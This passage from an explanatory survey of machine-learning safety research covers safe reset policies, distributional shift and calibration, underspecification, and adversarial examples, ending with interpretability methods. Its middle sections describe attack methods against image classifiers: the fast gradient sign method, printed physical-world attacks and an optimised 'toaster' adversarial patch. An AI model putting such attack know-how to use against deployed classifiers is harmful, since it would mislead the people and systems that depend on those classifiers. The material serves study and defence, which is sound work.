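where Q_reset is the estimate and Q_min is a threshold that the researchers choose. With a threshold of 0.4, the agent may take a step towards a cliff if its chance of getting back is 0.9. It may not take the next step if that would lower the chance to 0.3. Instead, the reset policy takes over and walks the agent back. As the reset policy improves, its estimates rise and the forward policy can go further.

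The estimates are least reliable in places the agent has never been, where they matter most. The researchers therefore trained 20 separate estimators in most experiments and stopped the agent if any estimate fell below the threshold. If the reset policy still failed to return after a set number of attempts, the program triggered a "hard reset", which in the real world means that a person puts everything back.

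In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78 percent without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the agent learned somewhat more slowly than an ordinary agent but eventually earned the same reward with half the hard resets. The largest gain was for a simulated running animal that could fall off a cliff. The animal needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a much higher reward, because it spent less time lying at the bottom.

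Too much caution could keep an agent from solving the task. In the grid world, an agent that stopped when any estimate fell below the threshold could fail to go far enough to find the goal if the threshold was high, while one that stopped only when all the estimates fell below it explored efficiently.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous situation until it has been in it or a similar one. The method therefore reduces the number of disasters but does not prevent the first. It also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. All the experiments were in simulation. For the robotics tasks, the researchers ran each experiment five times and reported the median of the runs that solved the task. They said most of these experiments had no failed runs, but leaving out any failures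 makes the method look more dependable than it was.

An action that the agent can undo can still cause harm. The running animal's reset reward depended mainly on whether it was upright and near its starting point. A robot with the same reward could break a vase, walk back and count as fully reset. The designer has to decide what the starting state includes, and penalties for side effects raise the same difficulty.

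The paper does not cite the 2016 agenda. The main problem it describes is the labour of training robots, which sit idle for much of their training until someone returns them to their starting positions. People at Brain could therefore work on safe exploration for ordinary engineering reasons, without any view about AI risk.

### What a system should do with unfamiliar data

Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. An office cleaning robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues added that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings are often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions of noisy ones. They wrote that some of them had seen this themselves. Amodei was therefore already thinking about such failures when he wrote the paper, two months before his interview.

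"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set two goals for a system given data unlike its training data. The system should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. If a medical classifier makes a wrong diagnosis with low confidence, it can refer the patient to a doctor, but a doctor may never review the same mistake made with high confidence. Safety checks that rely on a trained network have the same weakness. A robot that uses its own vision system to check whether the path is clear can get a confident wrong answer in the unfamiliar conditions where it needs the check.

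Engineers usually have plenty of labelled data from training and little or none from use, so they can't simply measure the new error rate.

### Importance weighting

Sometimes they can calculate it instead. Let x be the input, such as a recording, and y the correct output, such as its transcription. The usual assumption is called covariate shift:

p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x)

Here p₀ is the distribution of the training data and p\* is the distribution of the data the system receives in use. The equation means that recordings may be more or less common in use than in training, but each still has the same correct transcription.

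Suppose 90 percent of the training recordings are clean and 10 percent are noisy, and that a recogniser gets 5 percent of the clean ones and 40 percent of the noisy ones wrong. Its overall error rate is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5 percent

In use, half the recordings are noisy, so the error rate becomes

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5 percent

Engineers who don't know the separate error rates can still get the second figure by weighting each labelled recording by p\*(x)/p₀(x), the frequency of that kind of recording in use divided by its frequency in training. Clean recordings get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and noisy ones get 0.5/0.1, or 5. Out of 1,000 recordings, the recogniser gets 45 clean ones and 40 noisy ones wrong. With the weights, these count as 25 and 200 errors, which gives an error rate of 22.5 percent. Engineers can use the same weights to retrain the recogniser so that errors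 on noisy recordings count for more.

The method breaks down when the training data contain very little of what the system will meet. If only 0.1 percent of the recordings are noisy, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one, with a weight of 0.5/0.001 = 500. The clean recordings contribute about 2.5 percentage points to the estimate, and the rest depends on luck:

| Noisy recordings in the sample | Estimated error rate |
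|---|---|
| None, or one that the recogniser gets right | 2.5 percent |
| One that it gets wrong | 52.5 percent |
| Two, both wrong | 102.5 percent |

The true figure is still 22.5 percent, and the estimates average out to that over many samples, but any single estimate is nearly useless. The typical error is about 3 percentage points when a tenth of the recordings are noisy, but about 32 when only one in a thousand is. In that second case, the engineers would need roughly 100,000 recordings to bring the error back down to 3 points. If the training data contained no noise, the weight would be undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing 0.5 by zero.

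The assumption may also be false. A New Zealander's "pen" can sound like an American's "pin", so the same sound may have a different correct transcription in another country, and no weighting of American recordings would reveal this. Amodei and colleagues were particularly concerned that engineers cannot test the assumption without correct answers for the data the system receives in use, which they lack, so the system can fail without anyone noticing if the assumption is wrong.

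### Assuming less

Another way to cope with new data is to find a model so accurate that it is the best one for both the old data and the new. But nature is often more complicated than any model that engineers can fit. Amodei and colleagues were therefore interested in partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of the data and leave the rest open. Their example was a form of linear regression:

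y = w\*x + v, where the average of v is zero for every x

Suppose y is the time a robot takes to clean a room, x is the room's area and v is the delay from obstacles, which can be negative if the room is unusually empty. If the delays average zero for rooms of every size, engineers can work out w\*, the time per square metre, without knowing whether the delays are mostly small with a few very long ones or all about the same. The same w\* gives the best predictions, measured by squared error, when the robot moves to a building with larger rooms. But if cleaning time isn't proportional to area, for example because large rooms take disproportionately long, the predictions will be wrong in the new building.

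Engineers can go further and model only the errors. Suppose two programs listen for the word "stop" and nobody has checked their answers. If each is wrong with probability e, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

If the two programs disagree on 32 percent of recordings, each has an error rate of 20 percent, provided that both do better than guessing. The engineers can estimate this without knowing any of the correct answers. The method could work even on recordings so strange that nobody expects the programs to do well, because it only has to show that the error rate is high. However, two programs trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. The estimate would then be too low, because the programs would agree on wrong answers.

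Amodei and colleagues also compared these methods to contracts in software. A programmer can rely on a sorting function to return any list of numbers in order. The contract for most machine-learning systems is only that they will work well if the data in use have the same distribution as the training data. This condition is hard to check and rarely true, as Sculley and his colleagues had found with systems at Google. A better contract would need weaker assumptions. The cleaning-time model, for example, works for any mixture of room sizes if delays average zero. A contract could also require an agent to stay in situations from which a known safe policy can always recover. The threshold in *Leave no Trace* resembles this condition, but it relies on a learned estimate and so provides no guarantee.

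Detecting unfamiliar data is only useful if the system can then respond sensibly. An agent that can't understand someone in a noisy room could move closer, and one that struggles with accents could practise on accented speech. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers had hardly explored such responses.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a test of how a speech recogniser handles unfamiliar data. Researchers would train a good recogniser on a standard collection of recordings and then try it on noisy and accented speech. It could make mistakes there, but its confidence would have to match its accuracy, and it would have to do as well as before on ordinary speech.

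### Can a model's confidence be trusted?

Three years later, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large test of this kind on images, text and advertising data instead of speech. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* cited the 2016 agenda in its introduction for the view that safe deployment requires systems that can handle shifts in their data. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google Research, including Sculley, who had written about technical debt, and the other worked at DeepMind.

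They measured calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A common measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps by group size. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with 95 percent confidence and gets 85 percent of them right, and 400 with 60 percent confidence and gets 55 percent right. Its calibration error is

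0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points

A low calibration error doesn't by itself make a model useful. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Ovadia and colleagues therefore used other measures as well.

The researchers compared several ways to get better confidence estimates from a neural network. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. If the scores for two possible answers differ by 3, the network is 95 percent confident in the higher one. Dividing the scores by 2 reduces the difference to 1.5 and the confidence to 82 percent, without changing the answer. Engineers choose the constant using held-out data from the same source as the training data. The version of dropout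 they tested averages many predictions from one network, each made with different units switched off at random. An ensemble averages the predictions of separate networks that started from different random weights. When those predictions conflict, the average is less confident.

To create shift in the images, the researchers applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. For the advertising data, a set of 37 million examples, they randomly replaced categories such as a product type with others. The table gives the median calibration error over the altered versions, in percentage points, and then the level that the worst quarter of them exceeded:

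| Method | CIFAR-10 (small images) | ImageNet (photographs) | Advertisement clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7, 28.8 | 10.2, 16.4 | 9.7, 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9, 18.0 | 7.2, 12.9 | 11.3, 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4, 17.4 | 4.3, 10.9 | 8.5, 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7, 11.0 | 3.2, 5.3 | 10.0, 14.1 |

Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered and slightly distorted images, but much less well on strongly distorted ones. On the advertising data, it was worse than no correction. Its correction is a constant chosen on familiar data, so it can't adjust to unfamiliar data. The ensemble did best on the photographs and on the most distorted small images, and most of the benefit came from the first five networks. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the ordinary one, so the ensemble's size alone does not explain the result.

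Every method became less reliable as the shift increased. Most of the models trained on handwritten digits also gave highly confident answers when the researchers showed them letters, for which no digit is correct. In an experiment with DNA sequences, the researchers trained the models on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on those ten and 60 others. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65 percent of the predictions it made with at least 90 percent confidence.

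The 2016 agenda had encouraged researchers to study safety in simple settings first, but here the simplest test gave a misleading ranking of the methods. A Bayesian method that did best on handwritten digits, the smallest test, was hard to get working on the photographs and did poorly on the advertising data. The distortions also came from a program, and a new hospital or camera may change images in other ways. The ensemble is also more expensive, since its ten networks need ten times the computing and storage.

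### Equal scores, different behaviour

An ensemble works because networks trained in the same way can disagree, but that disagreement is a problem for a company that deploys just one of them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that training often leaves open which of many equally good models it will produce. The paper had 40 authors, most of them at Google, and Sculley was again among them.

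Their simplest example was an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, and the data reveal only that difference. Two very different diseases can therefore look identical:

β = 0.3 and D = 10: growth is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day

β = 0.7 and D = 2: growth is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 a day

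In this model, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and less than 5 percent at the peak of the second. A program that fits the early data perfectly could return either answer, depending on where its search began.

To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained each one many times and changed only an arbitrary detail, usually the random starting weights. They then compared the copies on ordinary held-out data and on "stress tests" designed to probe a particular weakness. For images, they used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 of BiT, a larger one that had first learned from about 300 million other pictures. These were the average accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

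| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. The larger network was far more accurate on every stress test, though its copies still differed. The researchers found no clear relationship between a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs and its accuracy on distorted ones, so an engineer could not have used the ordinary score to pick the copy that would handle distortion best.

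This differs from a more familiar kind of failure, in which every model learns the same fault from the training data. For instance, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink did predict cancer in the training pictures, so any accurate network would learn to use it, and retraining would reproduce the fault. When the copies disagree, however, the same data could have produced a better model, and the engineers got a worse one by chance.

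The group found similar disagreement in medical systems. They trained ten copies of a network that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the disease that Google's system screened for in Thai clinics. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on images from the four types of camera used in training, but differed markedly on images from a fifth. The evidence from a network for skin conditions was weaker. Ten copies of it varied in accuracy on some skin types, but the variation looked larger than chance would produce for only one type, and D'Amour and colleagues called that result exploratory.

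The researchers ran the initial training of the language model BERT five times, then adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences were. All 100 copies did about equally well on the ordinary test. The researchers also checked whether the copies treated a sentence about, say, a nurse as closer to one about a woman than to one about a man, and compared this tendency with the real share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies. Those that relied less on gender stereotypes were not noticeably less accurate.

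The researchers suspected a different shortcut in a model that predicted acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 American veterans. They thought it relied partly on when staff ordered blood tests, which depends on hospital routine as well as on the patient. When they shifted the recorded times and removed irrelevant tests, all 15 copies of the model did worse, by different amounts. Two copies with the same design changed their decisions about mostly different patients. A version trained without the times did just as well on the ordinary test.

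D'Amour and colleagues also used the idea of a contract, an explicit statement of how a model should behave that a stress test can prove false. They recommended writing such tests for each application, because models that passed one test often did badly on another. A result also applies only to the copy tested, so a company that retrains its model every month would have to repeat the tests each time. They warned that an ensemble is not an automatic remedy, because if some copies behave badly in a new setting, averaging all of them may be worse than carefully choosing a good one.

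The experiments probably understate the problem, since they mostly varied only the random numbers and not the many other choices that engineers make for convenience. But the researchers looked for disagreement on tests they had picked because models were likely to struggle, so a company can't use the figures to estimate how often the problem would matter in practice.

### Calibration in 2025 and 2026

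*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that newer image models stay fairly well calibrated when images are strongly distorted, whereas older ones become much too confident. The newer models tend to be underconfident on ordinary images, so a shift to unfamiliar images that makes them more confident can improve their calibration.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) at Imperial College London trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as new scanners, hospitals and patient populations, instead of artificial distortions. Ensembles were still among the most effective methods, and they worked best with networks already trained on very large image collections. Methods designed specifically for shift were not necessarily better than simpler ones. Adjusting a single network's confidence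 worked better when the data used for the adjustment included a few irrelevant pictures, such as close-ups of textures. But methods that improved calibration on unfamiliar data often made it worse on familiar data, the side effect that Amodei and colleagues had asked researchers to avoid.

Language models have the same difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that the models it tested were on average more confident than accurate, even without a deliberate shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusted models' confidence on mathematics problems in some languages, then tested them on problems in others. The calibration error was 14 percentage points using the probabilities the models gave to their own words, and 8 using the new method.

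## Experiments on misleading inputs and on what networks compute

The researchers who compared calibration methods distorted images with noise and blur chosen without looking at the networks. Someone who studies the network can cause more errors with a much smaller change. Google Brain ran a long series of experiments on images altered this way, called adversarial examples. It also ran a second series, on interpretability, to examine what trained image classifiers had learned and how they reached their answers. Several researchers worked on both.

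### How small changes add up

When Szegedy and his colleagues discovered adversarial examples, nobody knew what caused them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that they arise because networks behave too much like a simple sum. An earlier guess was almost the opposite, that deep networks are so irregular that wrong answers lie in tiny pockets all around the right ones.

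Take a model that multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker changes each input by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the changes push the output the same way, so it shifts by

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1

In general the shift is εmn, where ε is the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect here is 0.1 × 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.03, roughly 30 times smaller. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail on a change calculated from its weights.

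When converted to a probability in the usual way, an output of 0.5 becomes a 62 percent probability of "panda", and an output of −0.5 becomes 38 percent. With 10,000 inputs, the shift is 10, which can reduce the probability from 99.3 percent to 0.7 percent. A colour photograph of only 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers.

A deep network is more than one sum, but engineers usually build it from units that behave almost linearly, because such units are easier to train. Goodfellow and his co-authors therefore treated the network as linear in the neighbourhood of a given image, which led to the "fast gradient sign method":

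x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the error that training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the error changes as each number in the image increases. The sign keeps only the direction of that change, up or down. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the weights and lower the error, whereas this method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the error.

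The method caused a network to classify Goodfellow's panda image as a gibbon. The team also tested it on handwritten digits, changing pixel values by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left the digits easy for people to read. A simple one-layer model misclassified 99.9 percent of the altered digits. A stronger network misclassified 89.4 percent, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its mistakes.

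Averaging the predictions of twelve networks hardly helped, since the error rate was still 91.1 percent. Ensembles work well on blurred or noisy images because their members make different mistakes, but on adversarial examples they made the same ones. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so changing an input in one direction fools them all. To test this, they built adversarial examples for a deep network and ran two other models on them. When the deep network and a simple linear model both made a mistake, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to patterns it has learned, this happened 54.3 percent of the time. The team acknowledged that linearity did not explain all the shared mistakes. Because networks share mistakes, attackers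 can build an image that fools their own network and use it against somebody else's.

The RBF network got 55.4 percent of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 percent. The 2016 agenda later included this kind of caution with unfamiliar data among its goals. But RBF networks handle ordinary variation between images poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions went badly.

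Goodfellow and his co-authors had more success with adversarial training. Throughout training, they generated new adversarial examples for the network's current weights and counted errors on these as much as errors on ordinary images. This reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent and slightly improved the results on ordinary digits. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate on altered digits between 86 and 91 percent. But when the adversarially trained network made a mistake, it was still 81.4 percent confident on average.

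The paper thanks Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado for comments on drafts, so two of Brain's founders knew about this weakness 18 months before the 2016 agenda appeared.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but offered a different one. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces, and the linear explanation assumes that an image and its altered copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight line between them crosses many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction does. The assumption is therefore false if taken literally. However, a network's output can still change steadily across many pieces, and that would be enough for the method to work.

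### From image files to printed pictures

These attacks required someone to edit the numbers that enter the network. A robot or a phone gets its images from a camera, and printing, lighting and the lens might all disturb such slight changes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether the changes would survive. They printed original and altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, by hand and in normal indoor light, without carefully controlling the angle or distance. They then gave the photographs to Inception v3, a standard image classifier.

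They compared the gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, with two slower methods that take many small ones. The second of these moves towards the label that the network considers least likely, so the network might mistake a dog for an aeroplane rather than for another breed of dog. Each row of the table gives the percentage of 102 randomly chosen pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. Pixel values ran from 0 to 255.

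| Method | Largest change to a pixel | Altered image file | Photograph of original | Photograph of altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 16 | 36.3 | 79.8 | 36.4 |
| Single step | 4 | 33.3 | 72.5 | 52.9 |
| Many small steps | 16 | 28.4 | 72.9 | 49.0 |
| Least likely label | 16 | 1.0 | 71.1 | 60.0 |
| Least likely label | 4 | 9.8 | 76.8 | 75.8 |

The single-step method, the crudest, was the most effective on printed and photographed images. With changes of up to 16, it fooled the classifier on almost two thirds of the photographs, as many as when the team used the image files directly. The least-likely-label method was highly effective on the files, but printing and photographing the images undid most of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the slower methods find subtler patterns, which are easier to destroy.

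A real attacker can also choose which picture to use. When the team selected pictures whose altered files had already fooled the classifier with high confidence, the classifier correctly labelled only 5.1 percent of the photographs of pictures altered in a single step. Selection did not make the method with many small steps more effective, as the classifier's accuracy rose from 49 to 60 percent. Each test used only about a hundred pictures, so part of that difference may be due to chance.

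The researchers had full access to the classifier in these tests. As a demonstration, they also showed some of the prints to a phone app that used a different model. The app mislabelled them, but the researchers did not measure a failure rate. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), pointed out that the prints seemed to work only in limited settings, such as directly in front of the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone. Printing destroyed changes that did not account for the printer, but changes that did account for it reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero in many cases.

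### The toaster sticker

An attacker may not care whether anyone sees a change to an image, so the change need not be small. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané (a co-author of the 2016 agenda) and colleagues completely replaced a small part of the scene and left the rest alone. They designed a colourful round sticker to make a classifier output the label "toaster". A classifier was 97 percent confident that a photograph of a banana on a table showed a banana. With the sticker beside the banana, it was 99 percent confident that the photograph showed a toaster.

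An ordinary adversarial example works on one image, but the sticker was meant to work in any scene, so the team optimised it over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles. They tested it on 400 random images at each of several sizes. In some tests they attacked the same classifiers they had designed the sticker for, and in others they designed it for four classifiers and attacked a fifth. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in for comparison, was much less effective than any of the stickers. A version of the sticker disguised as a tie-dye peace sign kept much of its effectiveness.

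Brown and his co-authors attributed the sticker's effect to the way researchers set up the task. A photograph may show several things, but the classifier has to give it a single label, so it learns to pick out the most prominent object. The sticker is more prominent to the network than any real object. If this explanation is right, a system that labels each object separately should label the sticker a toaster and still detect the banana.

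The sticker worked on a third-party phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture, so an attacker who cannot examine the system would need a bigger, more obvious sticker. By 2021 other researchers had developed patch attacks on object detectors, and *PatchCleanser* (2021) presented a defence with a mathematical guarantee for image classifiers.

### Criticism from inside Google Brain

Most research on defences still assumed that attackers would make only tiny changes to an input. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (July 2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked which real attackers would be limited to such changes. Four of the five authors were at Google Brain, including Goodfellow, who had popularised the subject, and Justin Gilmer, who had worked on the sticker.

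In the usual test, the attacker receives a random image and may change it by no more than a fixed amount. Gilmer and his co-authors found these rules in well over 50 recent papers, many of which claimed to improve security. They then sorted possible attacks by what the attacker has to achieve:

| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the altered input from the original | No convincing example |
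| The content of a particular item has to survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not look suspicious | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera and human guards |
| The input has to carry some kind of content | Sending spam or malware |
| No limit | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can add an odd border to the picture because viewers do not mind it, and a spammer can write a message from scratch. Neither needs to make an invisible change to a randomly chosen item.

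Papers on defences often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car ignores it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so engineers need to build cars that can cope with missing signs. A classifier that resists subtle changes but misses unaltered stop signs more often might make the car less safe.

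They proposed a simple check, the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. At an error rate of 5 percent, this takes 20 attempts on average. Many defences made classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. If a defence raises the error rate to 12.5 percent, the attack takes only eight attempts on average.

The usual measure of how much an image has changed is also a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes many of the pixel values by a large amount. Resistance to small changes did not carry over to other attacks either. Gilmer and his co-authors took the best available defence for handwritten digits and altered only the background, leaving the digit perfectly readable. The defended network got every image wrong. They also drew lines across each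 digit at random angles, and typically needed six tries to cause a mistake.

The research was unreliable even by its own rules. The most damaging small change to an input is so hard to compute that researchers have to settle for the worst one their search finds. A poor search therefore makes a defence look stronger than it is. Other researchers had already shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported.

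Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point, and the paper gives his view separately. The others thought that a classifier with more errors should be easier to attack. He argued that the number of errors often matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The images that the gradient sign method produces are a vanishingly small share of all possible images, yet most of them fool an undefended network. Designers should therefore estimate how often they expect an attack. Suppose a defence costs 4 points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains 36 points on attacked ones. It is worth having if attacks make up more than

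4 / (4 + 36) = 10 percent

of the inputs. For one real defence, the break-even point was 7.1 percent.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to measure, and hoped a solution would also work on harder problems. Researchers instead found defences that did well on the measure but on little else, as Goodhart's law would predict. The criticism is strong against papers that claimed to secure real systems, but it does not affect the scientific reason for studying small changes, a reason Gilmer and his co-authors accepted.

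### A contest without the usual limits

Two months later, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image. Goodfellow and Christiano were among the six researchers who wrote it. A defender would submit a classifier that answered "bird", "bicycle" or nothing. Attackers could study its code and weights. To defeat it, they needed one image that every human judge considered an obvious bird or bicycle and that the classifier confidently labelled as the other.

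The classifier could decline to label any suspicious image. To stop it from always declining, the rules required it to label correctly at least 80 percent of a private set of normal images. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money, and attackers would share the other half in small prizes. The organisers planned to begin with a warm-up against three known attacks.

These rules address most of Gilmer's complaints. The attacker doesn't have to hide anything and can win by finding an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong. Average accuracy also becomes almost irrelevant, because a classifier that makes one confident mistake in a million pictures would do very well on a normal test but lose under these rules as soon as somebody found that picture.

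Brown and his co-authors wanted to prevent accidents as well as attacks. In their example, a home assistant confidently mishears a request and sends a private message to the wrong person.

Even so, a winning classifier might have been of limited use. It could recognise birds and bicycles in pictures much like the private set and decline to answer on everything else. That would be safe, but a robot that stopped for every unfamiliar picture would do little work. Surviving for 90 days would also show only that nobody had found a mistake yet. The idea of unrestricted attacks did spread. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), Chen, Mao and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions, reported on a contest that used ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train many classifiers.

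### The link to ordinary errors

Researchers had usually treated adversarial examples and mistakes on noisy images as separate problems. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and two colleagues, all at Google Brain, argued that adversarial examples follow from the mistakes on noisy images.

Imagine an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in it. For a linear model, a flat boundary divides the points it labels correctly from those it gets wrong. Random noise moves the image a long way, but in thousands of directions at once, and only the movement towards the boundary can cause an error. If the noise in each number has a standard deviation of σ, so does the movement towards the boundary. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. The distance d from the original image to the boundary is then

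d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the model gets 1 percent of the noisy copies wrong, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away, because a normal distribution has 1 percent of its area beyond that point. With σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.23.

Each small image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, contains 3,072 numbers. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves such an image by 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. A 1 percent error rate with this noise implies that there is an error only 0.23 away. An attacker who moves the image straight towards that error needs a change 24 times smaller than the noise.

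Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and his co-authors measured several networks. The nearest errors they could find were at about the distances the formula predicts, so the boundary looked roughly flat at that scale. This supports part of Goodfellow's linear explanation, even though the line from an image to its altered copy crosses many of the network's linear pieces.

They also used a theorem that does not require a flat boundary. If any classifier gets a share μ of noisy images wrong, and that share is below half, then at least half of the noisy images are within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary achieves this limit, and no other shape can exceed it. The limit rises slowly as the error rate falls. With σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the limit from 0.23 to 0.31, and cutting it to one in a million raises the limit to only 0.48.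 The theorem applies only to images that are already noisy, so the evidence for clean images comes from the measurements.

The connection meant that researchers could check a defence by testing it on noisy images. Ford and colleagues did this for several published defences that others had already broken, and none had improved accuracy on these images. The defences' inventors could have run the same test in an afternoon, without searching for the worst possible change to an image.

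Training against adversarial examples helped networks handle noise and blur, and training on noise gave some protection against small adversarial changes. Goodfellow and his co-authors had found almost no such protection in 2014, but they had used handwritten digits and weaker noise. Ford's team also found an exception with digits, where one network resisted small adversarial changes but did not get better at handling noise.

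Both kinds of training made classifiers less accurate on some other kinds of altered images. With the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary network was 85.7 percent accurate, while one trained on adversarial examples was 55.3 percent accurate. An engineer who tested only for small changes would have considered the second network safer. Another classifier was 57 percent accurate on very noisy photographs but only 10 percent accurate on the same photographs saved as compressed files, although people can hardly see the difference and nobody had designed the compression to fool the classifier.

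### Making pictures of what a unit detects

The gradient that produces an adversarial example can also help researchers study a network. In November 2017 Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published "Feature Visualization" in the online journal Distill. They chose one unit inside a network, left the weights alone and changed the input to make that unit respond as strongly as possible:

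x\* = the image x that maximises a(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's output. The search starts from random noise and changes the image in many small steps. Suppose a unit looks at a small square of pixels and has positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right. The image that maximizes its output is bright on the left and dark on the right, which shows that the unit detects a vertical edge. Nobody can tell what units in later layers detect just by looking at their weights, but the search still produces a picture for them. The pictures showed the familiar progression from edges in early layers, through textures and patterns, to objects in late ones.

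Without restrictions, the search usually produces fine speckle that strongly activates the unit but means nothing to a person. Olah and his co-authors thought this was closely related to adversarial examples. To get readable pictures, they discouraged speckle or required the picture to keep activating the unit when they slightly moved, turned or resized it. Brown's team used a method much like the second to make the toaster sticker robust.

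The drawback of these restrictions is that they also affect the picture. If a researcher rules out speckle and then sees a dog's head, the network may respond to the head, to speckle that the search was not allowed to use, or to both. A single picture can also mislead if a unit responds to several things. Olah and his co-authors therefore produced varied sets of pictures for the same unit and compared them with real photographs that activated it.

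### Testing for a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, or "testing with concept activation vectors", a method that lets people test whether a network relies on ideas they choose. A doctor could use it to check whether a diagnosis depended on the right signs, which a picture of one unit does not show. Gilmer was again a co-author.

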